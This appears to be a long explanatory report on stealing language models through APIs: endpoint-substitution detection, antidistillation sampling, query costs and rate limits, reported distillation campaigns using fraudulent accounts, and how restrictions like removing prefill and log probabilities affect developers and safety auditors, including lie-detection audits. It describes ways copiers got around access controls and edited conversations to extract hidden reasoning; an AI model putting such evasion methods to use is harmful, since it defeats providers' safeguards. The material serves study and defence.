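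With about 250 replies of up to 50 tokens each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for changes such as quantization and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. One host, Fireworks AI, disclosed semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests and so violates the second item on the checklist.

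Small changes are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a rival test that was better at detecting hidden system prompts, but neither that test nor the two methods it was compared with could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models.

Log probabilities make monitoring much more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used them to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. The data don't show whether a change came from a new model or new server software. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

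The group's 2026 method needs only the text of replies. It looks for prompts after which the two most likely tokens are tied, so that repeated requests at temperature zero return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and only one of the two is then returned. Checking five such prompts three times each was enough for good accuracy on test models. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints, one of which was explained by Together AI's redirect. The method works poorly on the newest Claude models, which reject a temperature setting and may produce hidden reasoning before the first visible token.

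Providers can also replace the model for only some requests. Mei and colleagues tested a method for detecting this that uses 200 replies per audit. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model in at most 6.9% of audits. When replies were long, it almost never detected substitution by the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it on GPT-6.

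None of these tests can show that an API is as precise as the theorem requires. A 10% substitution can shift a probability by 0.1, which is 2,000 times the allowance, and even a good test sometimes misses it. Confirming that a single probability hasn't moved by more than the allowance can take tens of millions of draws, as many as measuring it would. The tests also use fairly ordinary prompts, so they reveal little about the spliced strings that the algorithm queries.

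### Altering outputs to spoil a copy

A provider could also change its model's probabilities on purpose, so that the answers make poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed a way to do this while keeping the answers useful to customers. The server runs a small proxy model as a stand-in for the copy. For each possible next token i, it estimates a score Δ_i for how much training on that token would harm the copy's performance on some task. As *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) writes the rule, the server then samples from

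q_i = exp(log(p_i)/τ + λΔ_i) / Z,

where τ is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the alteration, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at zero, this is ordinary temperature sampling. Suppose "Toast" has probability 0.6 and "Chop" 0.4, the temperature is 1, and λΔ is 0 for "Toast" and 0.5 for "Chop". The altered probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52, so the server now slightly favors the word that makes worse training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* develops a successor that also takes into account how easily a copier could notice the alteration.

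Antidistillation sampling makes a model harder to copy, but it also gives customers worse answers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), it reduced a copy's accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 40% when it reduced the original model's accuracy by 20%.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that even this overstates the benefit, because a serious copier wouldn't stop after distillation. They trained a small model on altered answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems correctly. When the alterations cut the original model's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the copy ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage to the copy lasted when the original lost 86% of its accuracy, but by then the original's answers were very poor training data. The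 researchers think a provider would probably find even a 10% loss unacceptable. Their models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

The same paper tested summaries of hidden reasoning as a defense. A weak model expanded the summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, and the copier trained on the result. After reinforcement learning, the copier had improved about as much as it did from training on the original traces.

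The stealing theorem suggests that an alteration following one constant rule, such as a constant temperature, can hurt only copiers whose methods fall short of the theorem's guarantee, as ordinary distillation does. Such an alteration leaves the API an exact oracle for the altered distribution. If that distribution has low rank, a copier who can choose any prefix could make a copy within 0.05 of it. On problems like those the copy was built from, its success rate would be within five percentage points of what customers get.

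The altered logits would also have low rank. The server estimates Δ from the difference between the log probabilities of two slightly different versions of the proxy, so the altered logits are a weighted sum of three tables, one from the original model and two from the proxy. Their rank is at most the sum of the three tables' ranks.

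## Rate limits, prices and account checks

The last item on the checklist is an affordable number of queries. Even if an API answered every query perfectly, its provider would charge for each one, limit how many a customer could send per minute, and refuse some customers.

A rate limit makes the copier wait longer, while a cap on total queries reduces the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. If the algorithm needs a billion queries and the provider allows 10,000 a minute, the copier finishes in about 70 days. The theorem still holds, because a polynomial number of queries divided by a constant rate is still polynomial. If the provider allowed only 100 million queries in total, the copier would have to accept a less accurate copy, because the number of queries needed grows as the allowed error shrinks. For a large enough model, 100 million queries wouldn't guarantee even a poor copy.

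### What one tally costs

The algorithm's basic step is to send one prefix many times and count the first token of each answer. After n draws, the estimate for a token with probability p is typically off by about √(p/n). Half the sum of these errors over the vocabulary is roughly the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. It is largest when all O tokens are equally likely, in which case it is

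½ × O × √(1/(O × n)) = ½ × √(O/n).

Getting this down to ε therefore takes about O/(4ε²) draws.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, texts of 1,000 tokens and a total error of 0.1 (twice the error in the earlier examples), ε is 0.0001 and one tally takes 2.5 × 10^12 draws. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so at one token per draw, the tally for a single prefix would cost $125 million, not including any charge for the prompt.

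GPT-6 Astra would actually cost more, because it always reasons first and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. With 300 reasoning tokens before each answer, the tally would cost about $38 billion. Models that can answer without reasoning are much cheaper. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Sol, the tally would cost $25 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.50 per million, so the tally would cost $1.25 million with that model.

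The proof as written needs far more draws than this. Liu and Moitra give their bounds only as "poly", without working out the exponents. In one lemma, the copier estimates each token's probability to within ε/(10O), which in this example is one part in ten billion. For a token with probability one half, that takes about 2.5 × 10^19 draws, ten million times as many as above. A proof designed to use fewer queries could presumably need only the smaller number, since the lemma's conclusion concerns only the total error.

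Even the smaller number is a worst case, because real next-token distributions are very uneven. For these, (Σ√p_i)², an effective vocabulary size, can replace the O in the formula. If one token has probability 0.9 and a hundred others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the effective vocabulary is about 17 tokens, regardless of the size of the model's full vocabulary. Shorter texts also reduce the number a lot, because they allow a larger error per token and the formula squares that error.

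| Effective vocabulary | Text length | Allowed error per token | Draws per prefix | Output cost at $50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10^12 | $125 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2.5 × 10^9 | $125,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 2.5 × 10^7 | $1,250 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.005 | 100,000 | $5 |

The last tally costs 25 million times less than the first. A copier can't count on such savings at every prefix, because thousands of words can follow "My favorite word is", while only a few can follow "Fry the onions in the". The algorithm's spliced prefixes may also leave it unclear what kind of text the model should produce.

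### Cached prompts, batches and several samples per request

The prompt can cost much more than the answer. With a 500-token prefix, a copier sends 500 tokens and gets one back on every draw. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, the prompts for the worst-case tally would cost another $12.5 billion.

Three discounts reduce this cost. A provider can cache a prompt, storing the network's intermediate results and charging less when the same prompt is sent again. The draws stay independent because the server still samples a new answer each time. OpenAI charges $1 per million cached input tokens. It also halves its prices for batches, which are large groups of requests that don't need an immediate answer. Some chat APIs can also return several independent replies to one request and charge for the prompt only once.

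The table applies these discounts to the worst-case tally at GPT-6 Astra's prices. It leaves out reasoning tokens and assumes that the discounts can be combined and that the prefix is long enough to cache.

| How the copier sends the requests | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per request | $12.5 billion | $125 million | $12.6 billion |
| With the prefix cached | $1.25 billion | $125 million | $1.38 billion |
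| Cached and in batches | $625 million | $62.5 million | $688 million |
| Cached, in batches, 100 draws per request | $6.25 million | $62.5 million | $69 million |

Together, the discounts cut the bill by a factor of about 180, but it can't fall below $62.5 million because the copier still has to pay for 2.5 trillion answer tokens.

Anthropic's caching discount is larger. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, but $0.20 when the API reads them from the cache, and Anthropic says this discount combines with its 50% batch discount. With both discounts, the tally would cost $175 million on Fable 5.2, compared with $688 million on GPT-6 Astra.

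### From one prefix to the whole algorithm

A full run needs tallies at many prefixes. Suppose a copier only wants to reproduce a model's distribution over strings of 20 digits, and that this distribution has rank 10. The vocabulary is ten tokens, so each tally takes 100,000 draws, as in the last row of the first table.

At each length, the algorithm keeps up to ten representative prefixes and examines all ten one-digit extensions of each, up to 100 prefixes in total. To tell ten dimensions apart, it needs at least ten test continuations, and it finds the probability of each continuation after each prefix by tallying one digit at a time. Over all lengths, this takes about 150,000 tallies, or 15 billion draws.

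At GPT-6 Astra's prices, without reasoning or discounts, the output would cost about $750,000 and the input about $2 million. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the whole run would cost about $27,000. The procedure in the proof would cost more, because it uses a larger pool of continuations and needs tallies much more accurate than the finished copy. A company could perhaps afford to copy a model's digit strings this way, but nobody could pay for the same procedure on 1,000-token texts with a full vocabulary.

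### How long the limits would make a copier wait

Both companies sort customers into tiers and raise the limits as a customer's record with them grows. The table gives the standard limits for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and those that Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million |
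| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |

The limit on requests matters most for a tally, because each answer is only one token long. At 13,000 requests a minute, the copier uses under 2% of its output allowance. Sending a 500-token prefix that often would exceed the input limit, but Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward that limit. The worst-case tally would take about 366 years on Fable 5.2's Scale tier and 317 years on GPT-6 Astra's Grow tier. With 100 draws per request, the GPT-6 Astra tally would take a little over three years.

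Batch requests are cheaper but not necessarily faster. A customer on Anthropic's Scale tier can have 500,000 batch requests waiting at once. If a full queue cleared every hour, the worst-case tally would take about 570 years.

Anthropic also limits monthly spending to $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. The allowance renews each month, so formally the cap is another delay. At $200,000 a month, paying $175 million for the tally on Fable 5.2 would take 73 years. Larger customers can negotiate a custom tier with no monthly cap.

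These delays can also limit the total number of requests, because providers retire their models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August, after only a year. At 13,000 requests a minute, a copier could send about 6.8 billion requests in a year. The digit-string example needs 15 billion draws, so at one draw per request, the copier would be less than halfway through when a model with a one-year life was retired.

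### Distillation as companies practice it

Companies that copy models by distillation need much less data. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their replies) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published higher numbers in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns since February to seven labs based in China.

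| Company | Period | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

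Anthropic had already disclosed part of the Alibaba campaign in a letter to US lawmakers. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the letter reported 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The two periods overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added together.

Other American companies have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Google also reported coordinated campaigns against its models that month.

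The proof's worst-case tally for one prefix takes about 17,000 times as many draws as the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba. If those exchanges averaged 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, the whole campaign would have cost about $8 million at Anthropic's list prices for Opus models at the time, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The output alone for the worst-case tally would cost about 15 times as much at GPT-6 Astra's price. The campaign's actual cost may have been quite different, since the average length is a guess and Anthropic says such campaigns often rely on stolen payment details.

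Distillation is cheaper because the copier only wants a model that performs well on useful tasks, so it collects one good answer to each of many prompts and relies on training to generalize. The prompts can be ordinary. In the example Anthropic published in February, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights supported by complete reasoning. A copier can send that prompt through any chat endpoint, without needing prefill, log probabilities or a choice of temperature.

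Some of the reported copying didn't require the copier to write prompts. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The saved exchanges are a passive sample, so the stealing theorem doesn't apply to them, but they make good training data.

A change of model is also less of a problem for distillation than for the theorem's algorithm, which would have to restart its tallies. A company that distills can train on answers from both the old model and the new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

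Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a model that provides no conditional sampling oracle but still provides useful training data. It always reasons before it answers, and it rejects prefill. Yet *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. If that is right, restrictions that invalidate the guarantee didn't prevent distillation.

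### What the accused companies and outsiders say

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers because the records are private. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, identified them from network addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. It says that other companies confirmed some of its findings.

The US agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained with and without the collected data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation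 contributes to China's wider AI sector.

The day after the advisory came out, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Those models are open, while Anthropic forbids using Claude this way, which weakens the comparison. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also report that the ministry alleged a double standard and threatened to retaliate if the United States acts against Chinese companies.

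After the February accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, when Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress and keep a monopoly.

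The dispute is mostly about who copied, whether they were entitled to, and how much it helped them, so it hardly affects the comparison with the theorem. Even if Anthropic had missed nine tenths of Alibaba's exchanges, the worst-case tally would still take over 1,600 times as many draws as the campaign.

### Checks on accounts

Rate limits don't seem to have restricted these campaigns much. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of less than one per minute per account. Anthropic's current limit for the Opus 4 models starts at 1,000 requests per minute. Account limits can restrain a company only if the provider knows which accounts the company controls, so providers also check customers' identities and behavior.

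Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February it said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which fraudulent customers had exploited most. These checks determine who can send queries, but they don't change the probabilities the API returns. The theorem assumes that the copier can send queries.

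Anthropic puts some new customers in an evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, partly to prevent fraud, and raises the limits as they build up a history. It can also restrict how quickly any customer's use of a model grows. Each minute's traffic may exceed the customer's recent peak only by a set margin, so a sudden jump can cause errors even below the ordinary rate limit. This rule delays a large job at the start but doesn't limit its eventual size, and it doesn't apply to batches.

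Account age can also affect which technical rules apply. The checks that stop callers from editing a conversation around its hidden reasoning applied first to new accounts, where Anthropic says abuse related to distillation is most concentrated.

Providers also look for patterns across many requests. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic describes tens of thousands of variations arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It has built classifiers to find such patterns and shares technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The US agencies recommend similar cooperation. They also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. (They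 recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers too, a defense with the problems described in the previous section.)

Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days, so investigators can look for patterns by comparing a suspicious request with others from the preceding weeks. It doesn't offer these models under a zero-data-retention agreement unless it expressly authorizes an exception.

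Anthropic's terms of service and usage policy prohibit unauthorized distillation on an industrial scale, so it can close an account for distillation even if every prompt was harmless. The terms don't make copying technically harder, and a provider may have little chance of enforcing them against a company in another country. Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily a crime, which is one reason the two sides can agree that distillation is common but disagree about the legal basis of the accusations.

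### Would the theorem's queries stand out?

Anthropic lists three signs of a distillation campaign: very large volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. The theorem's queries would show the first two in an extreme form. Even in the digit-string example, the copier sends each of 150,000 prefixes 100,000 times. Many prefixes differ by a single added token, and the copier uses only the first token of each answer.

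Some honest customers send requests that partly resemble the theorem's queries. Programs that sort emails or support tickets often need only a one-word answer, and many applications begin every request with the same long instructions. But those requests normally end with different material, such as a new email. Researchers who study how much a model's answers vary repeat whole prompts, though usually far fewer times than the theorem requires. A provider could find the theorem's queries by counting identical requests.

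The third sign would be missing. A lentil soup recipe spliced onto a letter from a tax office is no use as training data, and a classifier for coding or reasoning requests might well not flag it. The volume and repetition of the queries would probably still attract attention, although there is no public test of this.

A provider that noticed a copier repeating a prompt to tally the answers could close the account, which would cap the total number of queries. It could also return a stored answer to repeated requests, which would make the tally worthless. Neither measure would do much harm to a distiller who sends each prompt once and has other accounts.

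## What the restrictions cost legitimate users

When a provider stops letting customers choose prefixes or read token probabilities, the change affects legitimate users as well as copiers. Developers used prefill to get answers in a format their software could read, and researchers used log probabilities to measure a model's confidence in its answers.

Providers have presented only some of the restrictions as defenses against copying.

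| Restriction | Reason the provider gave |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI limit edits before hidden reasoning | Distillation |
| Anthropic blocks requests to write out the reasoning | Its ban on reverse engineering and duplicating outputs |
| Anthropic ties some thinking blocks to one account | Privacy and distillation |
| Anthropic screens for cyber and biological harm | Misuse |
| Anthropic withdrew prefill | Newer models rarely need it |
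| Anthropic withdrew temperature and top-p | Prompting works more reliably |
| OpenAI retired raw completions | Declining usage |
| Google dropped log probabilities from Gemini 3 models | None |
| OpenAI fixed the temperature of GPT-5 reasoning models | None that users on its forum could find |

A provider may have unpublished reasons for a restriction. Compatibility with reasoning probably explains part of the lower half of the table. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* already ruled out combining prefill with extended thinking, so Anthropic would have had to redesign or drop prefill for models that always reason. But it also rejects prefill on Claude Opus 5, which can answer without reasoning.

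### Replacing prefill

One Japanese developer prefilled Claude's reply with an opening square bracket to make it return a list in JSON, a common data format. The developer recounts in *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026) that the code stopped working after a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, because the API rejected the request.

The developer then tested two replacements. Structured outputs worked when the schema defined a "keywords" field as a list of strings. But the developer also wanted to require JSON without deciding its contents in advance. A schema that specified only an object caused another error, and after the developer added the line required by the error message, the API returned an empty object. An instruction in the system prompt produced a list without a fixed schema, but this isn't guaranteed to work every time, so the developer recommends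 checking each reply and retrying if necessary.

Other developers had similar trouble. A user of the forum software Discourse asked in *Discourse AI* why a bot that had worked with Claude 4.5 failed with Claude 4.6. Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period, and pointed out that replacing prefills scattered across a large program takes time. ProAndMax wrote a wrapper that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the reply with the same words, and says the output is the same. That may usually be true for a short format marker, but the model might not follow the instruction, whereas a prefill guaranteed how the reply began.

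For most other uses, Anthropic recommends clearer prompts. Developers can tell Claude to skip introductions, and can delete any that still appear. They can put reminders in the user's message or have the model fetch them with a tool. If a reply breaks off, they can either quote its ending in a new prompt or retry the request. Retrying is cleaner, but a customer whose reply broke off after 3,000 tokens pays for those tokens twice.

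For classification, Anthropic suggests structured outputs or a tool whose input must be one of the permitted labels. The tool has become less dependable on Claude Fable 5.1, because Anthropic no longer lets callers force that model to use a tool. Callers can still guarantee that any tool call the model makes has the right form.

These reports come from a few developers, and none of them measures how much software broke. They suggest that customers who know exactly what format they want have a good replacement, while the rest have to accept occasional failures. Researchers who need the model to continue a specific reply have no equivalent.

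### Confidence without log probabilities

A company that uses a language model to sort insurance claims might want to send uncertain cases to a person. To do that, it needs a confidence score for each answer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes three ways to get one: ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question and count how often the answer recurs, or read the probability of the answer's token. If the API doesn't return log probabilities, the company can use only the first two.

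Users can easily ask a model how confident it is, but the answer is unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The uncertainty in their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. Larger models may describe their confidence more accurately, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it.

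The same paper found that repeating the question gave about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Repetition also had the best Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, but it cost about ten times as much to run. Token probabilities need only one request. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that they are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, so answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

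Counting also gives coarse scores. Ten repetitions can produce only eleven scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so an answer with a probability of 0.96 will usually get the same score as one with 0.999. A company that wants to automate only the safest cases can't tell the two apart.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) measured what log probabilities add. Only two of its nine models, Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini, returned them. For those two, log probabilities improved the ranking of cases by only 0.003 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they helped much more with setting a threshold. Most of the raw probabilities were above 0.99, so rounding to four decimals made many of them identical. Rescaling them with a fitted temperature before rounding spread them out, which raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could decide while keeping errors to 5% from 0–5% to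 63–75%. Rescaling wouldn't help a system that stored the exact scores, because it doesn't change the order of the cases.

Customers can also use a second model to judge the first. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for APIs that don't return log probabilities. It estimates in a single pass whether an answer is correct, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the largest version did. It replaces log probabilities for this purpose without giving a copier anything, because it doesn't use the first model's probabilities.

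### Multiple-choice tests

Researchers often grade multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". If the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.7, a single request for log probabilities reveals that number, while a single sampled answer shows only whether the model was right that time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting reduction in variance among the benefits of giving evaluators log probabilities.

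Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across them. The variance of that probability is 1/12. Sampling one answer per question adds an average of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. The standard error of the average score is therefore 0.9 percentage points if the evaluator can see the probabilities and 1.6 if the evaluator can only sample answers. An evaluator without probabilities needs three times as many questions to be equally precise, or several answers to each question.

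A short list of probabilities still helps. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting school exercises against AI cheating, gets a cautious lower estimate by assigning probability zero to any answer missing from the list. But its final detector uses 30 sampled answers so that it works with any provider. With 30 answers, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

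Withholding log probabilities hurts evaluators less when the model reasons before answering, because even with log probabilities they would have to ask each question repeatedly to average over the hidden reasoning.

### Fixed temperature

In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error that the model accepts only 1. Another said that the lack of the setting "broke our code, quite unexpectedly" and that they had gone back to GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 wasn't reliable enough. A third complained that OpenAI promoted GPT-5 nano as a replacement for GPT-4o mini even though the API rejected the old settings instead of ignoring them. Others thought the setting mattered less for a model that reasons before it answers.

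Some of the users wanted more than temperature zero could provide, including one who hoped for deterministic answers without hallucinations. At temperature zero, a model will still give a false answer if that answer is the most likely one, and rounding on the server can produce different answers to identical requests.

Temperature zero is good for picking the most likely label. Suppose a model that doesn't reason first gives "spam" a probability of 0.6 and "not spam" 0.4. At temperature zero, it almost always answers "spam". At temperature 1, it answers "not spam" 40% of the time. The customer can repeat the question and take a majority vote, but 25 votes produce "spam" only 85% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 100 votes. A reasoning model at temperature zero follows one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the answer it would give most often.

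High temperatures have uses too, such as making invented test data more varied. Developers can vary their prompts instead, though that also changes what they are asking for.

### Scoring text and tracing copied models

Raw completions let researchers study base models. Endpoints that reported prompt probabilities also let them measure how likely a model was to write a given text, which they can't do directly through a chat endpoint.

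Developers can use text scoring to find out whether someone else's model derives from theirs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests this by measuring how likely a suspect model is to continue passages from the original model's training data. If the API returns no probabilities, the investigator can estimate them by submitting the start of each passage several times and counting how often the next token matches. The experiment used 3 million passages on the open model OLMo-7B, with 16-token prefixes and up to 16 draws each. The ranking of the estimates closely matched that of the true probabilities.

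That adds up to as many as 48 million draws, the same kind the stealing algorithms make. A provider that blocked repeated prefixes to stop copiers would also block investigators looking for copies. But this investigator needs only a rough ranking, while Liu and Moitra's algorithm can need tens of millions of draws to estimate one probability.

### Software that edits conversations

Preserved thinking is the clearest case of a restriction that Anthropic introduced to prevent copying but that also affects ordinary customers. It bars users from changing the conversation before a block of hidden reasoning. Anthropic explains that a user could edit the earlier text to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, but acknowledges that changing earlier messages also has legitimate uses.

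The most common case is probably compaction. An AI agent that works for hours can fill the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, so the software replaces older messages with a summary. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a conversation.

Anthropic offers its own version of each. Its compaction feature summarizes older turns, keeps the newest ones word for word, and can prepare the summary while the agent works. Other features let developers change tools without editing earlier turns, or add a reminder that applies only to the current turn. Several of these features are in beta, and not every cloud platform has all of them. Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps don't have to change anything.

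Developers who can't update their software immediately can have the API drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. OpenRouter suggests using the setting's list of dropped blocks to find where the software edits old messages.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with the rule. If a user pastes a patient's name into the third message of a long conversation and the developer later deletes the name, Anthropic tells the developer to also delete every thinking block after that point, so Claude continues without that reasoning. The account restriction, however, protects privacy because someone who finds a leaked transcript can't use it in another account to reveal the reasoning inside.

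Anthropic says unedited conversations also let the API reuse cached prompts more often, which makes them cheaper and faster. It has published no figures on how many customers had to rewrite software or what that cost them.

### What safety researchers and auditors need

Researchers outside the companies use the same features to test whether models are safe. They can prefill a harmful or dishonest reply and see whether the model continues it or corrects itself. *Thinking Inertia* showed that they can no longer count on running such a test on every model. The gap is largest for the newest models, which safety researchers probably most want to know about.

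In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far this holds. They trained small networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries, and access to the model it was auditing.

More queries could largely replace deeper access when the auditor was checking whether a classifier treated two groups differently. The difference in treatment is measured as a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

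Another task was to detect a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random manipulated answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Access to the logit behind each prediction raised AUROC by 0.08, and access to the network's internal layers raised it further.

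In the last task, detecting when a large language model was lying, queries could make up for only part of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internal layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With one internal layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But detectors with full access and all the training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, and for some of these lies, more access made detection worse.

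The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and better auditing methods might do more with the same access. The results still show that log probabilities matter for some audits and hardly at all for others. Access to internal layers helped most in detecting lies, but commercial APIs didn't offer it even before the recent restrictions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even basic access should preferably include control of temperature and reasoning effort. Charnock and colleagues argue that these controls could help outsiders check the results that companies report. They also want evaluators to keep access to older models after new ones replace them, because no one can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available.

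### Researcher programs

The companies' researcher programs mostly offer funding. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* gives researchers credits to spend on any publicly available model. The company reviews applications every three months, and the credits expire after a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, a researcher who moves to another university can't transfer the credits and has to apply again. Researchers must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the FAQ refers those who think their work got them banned to the same policies.

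Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program, but no access to nonpublic or experimental models. It has a separate program for scientists, mainly in the life sciences. The credits help pay for tests that need many repetitions, but they don't add log probabilities or prefill to a model whose API lacks them.

Anthropic's safety program lets researchers ask to keep using retired models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models predate the withdrawal of prefill, so researchers can presumably still choose how the models' replies begin.

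*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as developers' control over who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish evaluators who act in good faith.

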